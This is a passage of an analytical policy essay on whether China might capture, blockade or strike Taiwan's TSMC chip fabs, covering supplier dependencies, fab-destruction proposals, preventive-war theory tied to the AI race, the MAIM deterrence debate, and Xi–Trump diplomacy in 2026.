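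The plan has a practical flaw. Fabs need regular deliveries from abroad, so pressure strong enough to frighten insurers would probably disrupt TSMC's production too, whatever Xi had promised. The purchase would also be difficult because American investors held 41 per cent of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei and 68 per cent of those traded in New York. If US regulators blocked their sales, Beijing would need to buy nearly all the other shares, including the Taiwanese government's.

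Taiwan has resisted smaller bids before. In 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed firm, offered to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing companies, and all three deals collapsed after Taipei began a national security review. Collins and Erickson want Taiwan's government to hold a "golden share" in TSMC that could veto any sale of control. But a government that was already giving in could waive its veto. The scenario depends mostly on whether Taipei would hold out and whether Washington would escort ships to the island.

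For a RAND study of what might happen after such a takeover, Martin and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise with US officials, congressional representatives and people from industries that use chips. In one scenario, Taiwan agreed to unify after a year of Chinese quarantine, and Beijing took over TSMC without interrupting production. The industry players wanted to keep doing business with TSMC and worried more about ill-considered American restrictions than about its new owner. The government players wanted strong and immediate action, but nothing they proposed would have reduced American dependence in the near term.

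The exercise supports Collins and Erickson's fear that TSMC's suppliers and customers would not cut it off, but the evidence is weak. No team played China, Taiwan or America's allies, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would make some of the most important decisions. The organisers also decided in advance that skilled Taiwanese workers would flee, so the exercise can't show how many would leave.

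### What a captured fab needs

Mark Liu, TSMC's former chairman, has said the company's fabs depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States, according to The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024). There are few published estimates of how long a fab could run without each foreign input, so the last column below is mostly rough judgement.

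| What the fab needs | Who controls it | How long production could last without it |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing and spare parts for EUV machines | ASML and its suppliers, mainly Dutch, German and American | Probably weeks to months for the newest chips |
| Parts and support for other chipmaking machines | Mostly American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | Probably months, with output falling as machines failed |
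| Photoresist and other chemicals | Mostly Japanese firms | Until stocks ran out or expired, probably months |
| Design software and licensed designs | American firms, and Arm in Britain | Chips already in production could continue; new ones would be much harder |
| Experienced engineers | The engineers themselves | Perhaps days for the most complex machines |
| High-bandwidth memory, for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Until stocks ran out |
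| Electricity | Beijing, if it controlled the sea around Taiwan | Hours or days, but Beijing could restore the fuel supply |
| Foreign customers | Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others | Indefinitely, if the Chinese state covered the losses |

EUV machines are the tightest constraint on making the newest chips. An analyst at the research firm IDC told The Register that the machines would probably not last long without ASML's support. Yadav and Reason write in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them.

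Losing access to design software would matter less at first, because the fabs hold the masks, the plates that carry each chip's pattern, and China could use them to keep printing existing designs without their owners' consent. Losing customers would also be a minor problem if Beijing wanted the fabs mainly for Chinese AI companies, though it would lose the revenue that pays for each new generation of machines.

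Engineers may be the hardest input to secure. Beijing could stop them from leaving, but Collins and Erickson point out that forcing people to do precise work well is much harder. Output could collapse if staff took less care than usual. Many of TSMC's executives are US citizens or have children who are, and the disappearances of prominent Chinese business figures would give them another reason to stay away.

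SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, so Chinese engineers could probably keep some of TSMC's older lines running after the newest ones had failed. For leading-edge chips, however, the evidence favours those who doubt the factories are worth seizing. China might get some months of declining production, but anything longer would need the consent of foreign suppliers. Pham and Scholten similarly argue that only a self-sufficient TSMC would invite seizure.

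### Whether ASML can switch off its machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post carried the report as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, which cited unnamed sources saying ASML had reassured Dutch officials it could do this remotely. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and The Register noted that it was unclear how a remote shutdown would work.

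The claim that the EUV machines can be shut down remotely is plausible, but the companies have not confirmed it. A remote shutdown might add little, since the machines would fail before long if ASML withdrew its engineers and parts. It would mainly deny China the first weeks or months of production. The reported ability covers only EUV machines, so lines that make older chips without them could keep running.

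Disabling the machines would be less useful against a takeover by coercion. TSMC would still be a lawful customer, and ASML would have to disable its biggest client's machines while the two countries were at peace. The Dutch government would face the same choice that divided the players in RAND's exercise.

### The proposal to destroy the fabs

Some American writers want to make sure that China could not capture working fabs. The best-known proposal is *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

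The paper "Broken Nest" argued that China was becoming too strong for the threat of American intervention to deter it. It cited a Chinese analyst with navy connections who said that the People's Liberation Army aimed to take Taiwan in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. The paper proposed replacing the threat of a great-power war with penalties that Washington could support without fighting.

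Under McKinney and Harris's proposal, the main penalty for an invasion would be the loss of TSMC. Taiwan would threaten to destroy the company's facilities if China invaded, and might automate the destruction so that Beijing could not hope for a last-minute change of heart. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate chip engineers, and Taiwan would publicise plans to fire missiles at Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. Washington would lead a ban on chip exports to China. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as a precedent, because it threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany attacked.

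Critics often leave out the second half of their proposal, which was that Washington should state plainly that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would see waiting as tolerable. They conceded that none of the penalties would be enough alone and that China could probably conquer Taiwan.

The threat was meant to hurt China as well as to deny it a prize. McKinney and Harris noted that Chinese factories made only 6 per cent of the chips China used in 2020, and that TSMC was China's most important supplier. Export controls have since weakened this part of the argument, as they have the silicon shield.

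Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said in November 2022 that he didn't think the United States "would ever allow" China to take the factories intact, according to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. The following March he told Semafor that controlling them would make China "the new OPEC of silicon chips" (*The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades*, 2023). He compared destroying them to Britain's assault on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940, an attack that killed more than 1,000 sailors. Asked whether the factories would be gone, he replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact."

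Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated as the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote in 2023 that destroying the fabs was "not just a Taiwanese decision", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be*. McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to threaten to destroy the fabs and perhaps carry out the threat. Under Colby's version, the United States might destroy them against Taiwan's wishes.

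### Replies from Washington and Taipei

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, its analyst David Sacks (not the former White House AI czar of the same name) argued that the threat would not deter Beijing because China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming island. He also argued that if Chinese leaders decided to attack, they would already have accepted the economic cost.

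Sacks also thought the threat would harm Taiwan. Chinese state media were already publicising an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and Foreign Minister Qin Gang repeated the phrase the next month. Global Times' *US 'chip war' puts Taiwan's semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023) cited O'Brien's remarks in calling some American elites "increasingly hysterical". Sacks worried that such talk would convince Taiwanese people that Washington saw them as a pawn, and make them less willing to fight.

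His last objection was that destruction is unnecessary, because the United States could stop its companies from supplying and servicing the fabs. Taiwanese officials agree. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in October 2022 that even if China got hold of "the golden hen, it won't be able to lay golden eggs", Semafor reported. The bureau reasoned that the fabs cannot keep advancing without foreign machines and very pure materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Security Bureau No Need to Destroy TSMC's Fabs if China Invades*.

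The table above supports Sacks on this point if the suppliers stay united. Collins and Erickson doubt that they would, because cutting off TSMC would also cut off the suppliers' own chips. Yadav and Reason also doubt that governments could sustain sanctions. The best remaining argument for destroying the fabs is that it would not require years of cooperation among allies.

But the threat is hard to make credible, because Taiwan's leaders would have to wreck the country's most important industry just when they needed people to keep fighting. Yadav and Reason add that American advice to do so could suggest that little help was coming, and that the United States would have less reason to retake the island afterwards. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* notes that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and argues for a chip embargo on China instead.

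### What China could still gain

Even if the newest production lines soon stopped, China could still learn from the people who ran them. Collins and Erickson compare this gain to Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German rocket specialists and their colleagues to the United States after the Second World War. The US Army estimated that their help advanced American rocketry by ten years. But the United States could build whatever the Germans designed, while TSMC's engineers would be working in a country that could not buy an EUV machine.

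China can also get some of this knowledge without a war. TSMC runs a fab in Shanghai and a more advanced one in Nanjing, which has made 16-nanometre chips since 2018. *Star Hostage* (2025) describes significant movement of engineers and support staff between TSMC's Chinese fabs and Chinese-owned ones. An attack might give China more experts, but it could also drive away Taiwanese engineers who would otherwise have taken jobs there.

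Taiwan's older fabs would be easier to keep running because many of them do not need EUV machines, but they would also be less valuable. Collins and Erickson expect China to become the largest producer of older chips anyway, so capturing more of that capacity would not be much of a reason to attack.

Bargaining power is probably the most valuable thing China could gain. Even idle fabs would give it some leverage in a settlement if other countries badly wanted them to reopen. Beijing could offer to resume exports in return for an end to sanctions, recognition of its rule over Taiwan or looser export controls. The foreign suppliers would have leverage too, because only they could get the newest lines running again. Collins and Erickson expect a standoff in which each side could do the other severe economic damage.

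That leverage would last only until other countries had built enough fabs to replace Taiwan's. Beijing could get much of it through a blockade, without conquering the island.

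## The view that China might cut off the factories to slow American AI

If Beijing only wanted to slow American AI, it would not need to keep Taiwan's fabs running. It could stop them with missiles or a blockade, without invading. The main objection to the view that China wants the factories as a prize therefore does not apply here.

### The four premises

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025), an article by two Washington researchers for the legal and security website Lawfare, gives the fullest version of this argument. They reason that the American lead in AI depends on Taiwan's chips, that China can no longer buy the best of them, that Beijing may come to see the American lead as permanent, and that America will depend less on Taiwan as TSMC builds plants in the United States. If they are right, an attack would help China catch up, but it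 would help less with each year Beijing waited.

The dependence on Taiwan is the best supported of these claims. But stopping the fabs would only cut off new chips. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, so the American lead in compute would stop growing but not disappear. It is uncertain how long this would delay American AI.

China is less cut off from the chips than it was when the article appeared. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick had good evidence of a shortage. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power in China", and DeepSeek had to delay a model for lack of chips. Since then Washington has cleared some Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, and Chinese labs also rent American chips abroad. In a war over Taiwan, Washington would very probably end both the sales and the rentals. Chinese labs would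 then lose much of their compute at once, while American labs kept theirs. An attack could therefore widen the gap in compute at first and narrow it only later, if Huawei's suppliers kept producing chips while TSMC could not. The more American chips China can use, the more it would lose by attacking, which is why the technology analyst Ben Thompson would let it buy Taiwanese-made chips again.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that senior Americans, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, say AGI might be decisive, and that Washington justified its export controls partly on that ground. They don't predict this themselves, but Chinese leaders could draw the same conclusion as the Americans. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more generally that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything,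 also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments put survival first, a rival has a strong reason to stop the leader before it gets there.

The remaining premise is that an attack would hurt American AI most in the late 2020s. TSMC's Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected the United States to have no meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030, because packaging and research would take years to follow. The late 2020s are also politically busy. Xi Jinping has told the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

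Even so, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will remain the primary factor in Beijing's decision. In their view, the Party has staked its legitimacy on Taiwan, and AI is an additional incentive. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back, such as a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the army and its lack of combat experience. They argue that an attack might look more attractive if it promised both unification and a more even AI race.

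### Gallagher's warning and Beijing's reply

On 28 October 2026 Mike Gallagher made a similar argument at a defence policy event in Indiana. He said that if Beijing thought the American lead in AI had grown too large, it might take control of Taiwan to block American progress. China would then either control TSMC or shut it down, and could use economic threats to extort the rest of the world. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported his remarks in *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机*, citing Bloomberg.

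Gallagher chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party before leaving Congress in 2024, according to the 21st Century China Center's profile *Mike Gallagher*. He now runs the defence business of Palantir, a software company that sells to the American military and stands to gain if Washington spends more on preparing for such a war. He offered no evidence, at least in the published accounts, that Chinese leaders think this way.

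Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang replied the same day that Taiwan was an internal matter and that Beijing would tolerate no outside interference. Liu added that closer cooperation between companies on both sides of the strait, in semiconductors and other fields, was the right path. Liu was restating standard policy and neither confirmed nor denied the motive Gallagher described. Lianhe Zaobao also noted that an American intelligence assessment in March had called an attack extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure.

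### Why a government might attack before it falls behind

The theory behind these warnings starts with the question of why governments ever fight, since wars are expensive and both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects who would win. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives the example of a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over 80 per cent of the expected spoils, both would be better off, because neither would have to pay for the fighting.

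The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such bargains can fail. Governments keep their strength and resolve secret and have reasons to bluff, so they may disagree about who would win. Even if they agree, they may still fight because the balance of power is about to change and neither can trust the other to honour a bargain afterwards. Theorists call this a commitment problem, and it is the usual explanation for preventive attacks.

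Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but expects only a 30 per cent chance once American AI has matured, and that each side would lose a tenth of the value at stake by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to China. Later, the United States could offer as little as 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and China would do no better by refusing. The United States might gladly promise 0.5 now to avoid a war, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once China was weak.

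*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that AI makes it harder than usual for the United States to reassure its rivals. A government that breaks its word normally loses reputation and cooperation, but those losses may look trivial to a country that is about to dominate the world. Governments also change, so Beijing could completely believe an American president's assurances and still worry about the next president.

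German generals in 1914 were readier for war because they feared that Russia would be too strong to fight within a few years. In the early 1960s American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but decided against it. A government that fears a rival's growing strength also has to believe that force would work, with losses it can bear, before it attacks.

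### Burdette and Demelash on AGI and preventive attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND applied this theory to AGI. They identify four factors that should affect whether a government attacks: how large a shift in power it expects, how well an attack would prevent that shift, what it would lose by attacking, and how far it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway. The last factor includes the fear that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands without going to war. A government that expects to live peacefully with a more powerful rival has little reason to attack it.

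Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that an attack to preserve one country's monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent a monopoly. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

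That ordering counts against the view that China would strike Taiwan's fabs. As long as the United States leads, a Chinese attack to stop it would be less likely than an American attack, after the United States had built AGI, to stop China from following. But the framework covers preventive attacks in general, and Taiwan is an unusual target. China has other reasons for wanting the island, and attacking it would damage American AI without striking American territory. Both facts should make an attack there more tempting than one on data centres in Texas.

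The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to passages quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, it is highest if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind can expect to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that people who advise governments on AI could make war more likely by persuading leaders that AGI will be enormously powerful.

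### An illustration of how large the AI motive would have to be

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that Chinese leaders would attack Taiwan only if

p × r × L + s × B > C

Here p is their estimate of the chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead in AI, r is the share of that risk that an attack would remove, and L is what China would lose if the United States gained that lead. The chance of taking Taiwan is s and Taiwan's value to Beijing is B, so s × B is the expected value of taking it. C is the expected cost of the war, including the loss of China's own chip supply.

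If leaders put p at 10 per cent and r at 30 per cent, and expect no other gain from the attack, p × r is 0.03 and L must exceed about 33 times C. If instead the expected value of taking Taiwan covers 80 per cent of the cost, the gain from AI has to cover only the remaining 20 per cent, so L must exceed only about 7 times C.

| China's estimate of the chance of a decisive American lead (p) | L needed if AI is the only motive | L needed if taking Taiwan covers 80% of the cost |
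|---|---|---|
| 1% | 333 × C | 67 × C |
| 10% | 33 × C | 7 × C |
| 50% | 7 × C | 1.3 × C |

The middle column fits a missile strike on the fabs, which would slow American AI but not bring unification, and might increase Taiwanese opposition to it. The last column fits an invasion, or a blockade that Beijing expected to end in Taiwan's surrender.

L also cannot be many times larger than C. The worst that American AI could do to China's leaders is end their rule, and losing a war over Taiwan might do that too. If they thought the war had a one-in-ten chance of ending their rule, C would be at least a tenth of the largest possible L, so L could be at most ten times C. At p = 10 per cent, AI alone would never justify an attack, but it could tip a close decision. This agrees with the caveat in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick that politics comes first. At p = 50 per cent, AI could be reason enough to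 attack even if Beijing had no wish to rule Taiwan. The argument therefore depends mostly on what Beijing believes about AGI.

It also depends on timing, which the formula leaves out. New chips take months to get from a fab into a working data centre, and a lab close to building AGI would probably already have most of the chips it needed. Stopping TSMC would therefore reduce the risk most if China did it years in advance, when the evidence that AGI was coming would be weakest. By the time the evidence was convincing, an attack on the fabs might be too late.

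Specialists disagree about whether that early period is the dangerous one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes both views. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, partly because it tempts companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

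### What Beijing seems to expect from AGI

Chinese leaders say little about AGI and show little sign of expecting it soon. Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, writes in the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official thinking agree that Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They describe a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model, and they expect open models to win influence abroad over the long run.

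The Chinese government's emphasis on adoption is consistent with that. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Chinese researchers are also exploring routes to advanced AI other than large language models, including "brain-inspired" designs. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, scepticism that today's methods will scale to superintelligence also seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

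The evidence pointing the other way is thinner. Patell and Guest quote research finding that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing may therefore doubt American assurances that private labs are independent. DeepSeek's chief executive does take AGI seriously. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, helped by weak security at American labs, so Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if a lab began to automate its own research.

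The evidence comes mostly from experts and published policy, which may lag behind private views or disguise them. It doesn't show what Xi Jinping thinks, and he would make any decision to attack. Still, it makes a high value of p unlikely for now. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept that Beijing may be betting that the talk of AGI is overblown, but they worry that American progress, further export controls and alarming speeches could force it to reconsider while Taiwan's fabs still matter.

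### Whether AGI would bring an easy victory

Even if China's government expected the United States to build AGI first, it might not expect to be at America's mercy, because China has nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of them in one strike or shoot down whatever was left. Fearon argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not make either possible. Nobody could test such an attack realistically in advance, and a defender has many cheap countermeasures, such as using decoys, moving missiles at random, and keeping command systems off any network. So even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

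This is a good reason to think that L is smaller than talk of decisive advantage implies, but it applies less well to Taiwan. Nuclear weapons protect China from invasion, but they do not help it take an island that the United States may defend. American AI could leave China safe and still put Taiwan permanently beyond its reach, for example through better missile defences, drones and submarine detection. That loss might be enough for a leader who regards unification as essential to consider an attack.

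The same distinction limits what American reassurance could do. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk of war by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. Their options include public pledges, rules about respecting other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave, and limits on what some hardware can do. They admit that such promises would hardly be credible if Beijing were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power. But Beijing may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy its rivals. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, they would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent, and modest reassurance might be enough. A promise to respect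 China's survival would still leave open what the United States would do about Taiwan.

Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike were possible.

### Cheaper ways to catch up or slow the United States

An invasion or blockade would hurt China more than most other ways of dealing with an American lead. Chinese labs already copy American models through distillation, and they could steal the models outright. If this keeps China only a few months behind, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney gives this as one of the main reasons China might leave American AI alone, but cautions that a shortage of chips could prevent Chinese labs from competing even if they had the same models.

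In the illustration, suppose that copying and theft halve China's estimate of the risk, from 10 to 5 per cent, at little cost. L would then have to exceed about 67 times C if AI were the only motive, or 13 times C if the gains from taking Taiwan covered most of the cost. Both multiples are above the limit of ten.

Beijing could also interfere with American AI directly. Delaney ranks the options from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, covert sabotage such as cutting cables, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear weapons, which could damage electronics across the country if detonated high in the atmosphere. The likelihood falls steeply as the severity rises. China also has milder tools, such as the restrictions it placed in 2025 on exports of the rare earth metals and magnets that American industry needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see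 those restrictions as a sign that China is growing more willing to escalate, though the restrictions also show that Beijing can put pressure on American supply chains without a war.

Less drastic options weaken China's case for attacking Taiwan only while they work. American labs are already making distillation harder and could improve their security against theft. If those defences succeeded, China would fall further behind and have fewer peaceful ways to respond.

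### Mutual sabotage and its critics

Some American writers think that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no country would try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres.

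The proposal is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Delaney divides the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 per cent). The second is that, given this, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent). The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). The combined probability is about 25 per cent.

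That looks much higher than the low probability of war in Burdette and Demelash, but Delaney counts any interference that causes a six-month delay, including cyberattacks, and most of it would fall well short of war. The three numbers are also personal judgements, and lowering or raising all three by ten percentage points would move the result to 15 or 39 per cent. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

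Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), answered Hendrycks and his co-authors in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so is not believable. Because AI improves in many small steps, neither would know enough about the other's progress to be sure when to attack. And if both governments were ready to attack on ambiguous evidence, each would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake.

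Delaney partly answers the second objection by arguing that vague threats can also deter. Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. A government could also make its limits clear by starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate. Mutual assured destruction is still a poor comparison, as Mazarr argues, because it kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, while MAIM depends on first strikes that work.

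American data centres are scattered across a continent, but most of the world's leading-edge fabs and advanced packaging plants are on Taiwan, within reach of China's shorter-range missiles. China could stop them without nuclear weapons, so the objection that the targets are too many and too distant is much weaker here. The objection about timing is stronger, because an attack on chip supply has to come long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

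RAND's alternative is to make attacks less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their model is the Cold War, when both superpowers became more secure once their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy that includes formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence on Chinese AI, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

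Much of this advice concerns data centres, which RAND, as quoted by Clark, wants to be "dispersed, hardened, and redundant". Spreading them out would do little to protect American AI from an attack on Taiwan, since nearly all of them use chips from the same fabs. Resilience against such an attack would mean stocks of finished chips and spare parts, other sources of memory and packaging, and leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan. Each of these would lower r, the share of the risk that China could remove by attacking. Stocks could be ready within a year or two, but new fabs and packaging plants take much longer. Until they open, Beijing would know that its chance to slow American AI this way was running out.

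## The view that Beijing's decision turns on politics and military odds

The People's Republic has claimed Taiwan since its founding in 1949, nine years before anyone built an integrated circuit. Some analysts therefore think chips barely affect Beijing's decision whether to attack. In their view, China's leaders want Taiwan for political reasons, and the decision depends on what Taipei and Washington do and on whether China's military can win.

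### A claim older than the chip industry

David Sacks, who opposed threats to destroy TSMC, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* that Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible than about the economic cost of a war. He accepts that the risk to Taiwan's foundries helps deter China by making a war more expensive. But if Taiwan formally declared independence, he writes, China would almost certainly attack regardless of the economic damage.

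This example isolates the political motive, since Taiwan's chips would be worth as much to China after a declaration of independence as before. It is also the extreme case, and the same deterrent might be enough to hold Beijing back in a year without a declaration.

Sherry Hsiao applied the argument to AI in a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. She thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Taiwan was already central to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the Communist Party's goal of restoring China's wealth, power and territory by 2049. Japan took the island from China's last imperial dynasty in 1895, so the Party would consider the goal unfinished without it. Xi Jinping, who is 73, has also tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Party rule in his lifetime.

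American needs have changed much more. OpenAI, for example, turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country trying to win the AI race can't let its chief rival control the industry the race depends on.

Hsiao's main evidence about Beijing is that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC. She reasons that Xi would not do this if he wanted Taiwan for its fabs. This inference is weak, because a government preparing for war would also want its companies to stop relying on Taiwanese chips beforehand. The proposal is stronger evidence that Beijing does not expect to run TSMC's fabs soon.

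### Whether chips appear in Chinese statements

The National People's Congress's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) supports the political reading. Article 3 traces the Taiwan question to the civil war, and the law's three grounds for using force are all political. Article 9 commits the state to do its utmost to protect the property of Taiwanese civilians and foreigners if it uses force. No article mentions chips, although TSMC was already the world's largest foundry and Addison's *Silicon Shield* had been published four years earlier.

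Xi met Donald Trump three times in 2026 and raised Taiwan each time. In Beijing on 14 May, he warned of conflict and called "Taiwan independence" and peace across the strait "as irreconcilable as fire and water", according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, he asked the United States to oppose "Taiwan independence", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he said Washington should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

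None of the three accounts mentions chips. Xi discussed AI in September and November, but separately from Taiwan and mostly as a shared risk. He told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about export controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) also kept the subjects apart. One Chinese expert discussed the new American limits on renting advanced chips as a trade dispute, and another discussed Taiwan as a question of strategic stability. The Chinese embassy's reply to Mike Gallagher, which Lianhe Zaobao reported, mentioned semiconductors, but only as a field for cooperation.

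This silence is weak evidence on its own. A leader who wanted TSMC would have good reason not to say so, because saying it would make TSMC's customers move their orders elsewhere faster. The accounts of what Xi said also come almost entirely from Chinese sources. The White House left Taiwan out of its summaries of the May and September meetings, according to WNYC's *China's leader warns Trump* and Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump said after the September summit that he and Xi had not spent much time on Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*.

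Beijing's requests are more informative, because each one uses up some of its bargaining power. Xi has used these meetings to press for American opposition to Taiwanese independence, and observers expected him to press in September for an end to arms sales. Trump has given him part of what he wants. After the May summit, Trump held back about $14 billion of arms for Taiwan and called the package a "very good negotiating chip", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi summit in Washington begins with great fanfare but low expectations* (2026). He also told Fox News that he did not want anyone to declare independence "because the United States is backing us", the German broadcaster DW reported.

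According to the Chinese account, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* points out that this is Washington's long-standing wording and is weaker than the "opposes" that Beijing has sought. If politics drives Beijing's decision, the choice of verb could matter more to it than a year of TSMC's output. Each concession also gives Beijing a reason to think waiting will work.

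### Military exercises around the island

China's largest military exercises around Taiwan have followed political events. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit, Chinese missiles landed in the waters around Taiwan. Large exercises followed Lai Ching-te's inauguration as president in May 2024 and his National Day speech that October. Another came in December 2025, soon after Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan. Beijing presented the exercises as warnings to "separatists" and their foreign supporters, not as a response to chip controls.

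The exercises are also useful practice. Several seemed to rehearse a blockade, and Chinese military writing lists a "joint blockade campaign" among its five main types of joint operation, according to *Lights Out?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025). The army has practised landings with civilian vehicle ferries and is building special barges for getting vehicles ashore. Frequent exercises could also let it turn a drill into a real blockade with little warning.

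Between military exercises, Beijing has tried to divide Taiwan politically. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) describes harsh threats against Lai's Democratic Progressive Party alongside economic offers to opposition leaders, businesses and young people. This approach makes sense for a government that still hopes to win without fighting, and Taiwan's 2028 presidential election gives Beijing a reason to wait and see whether it works.

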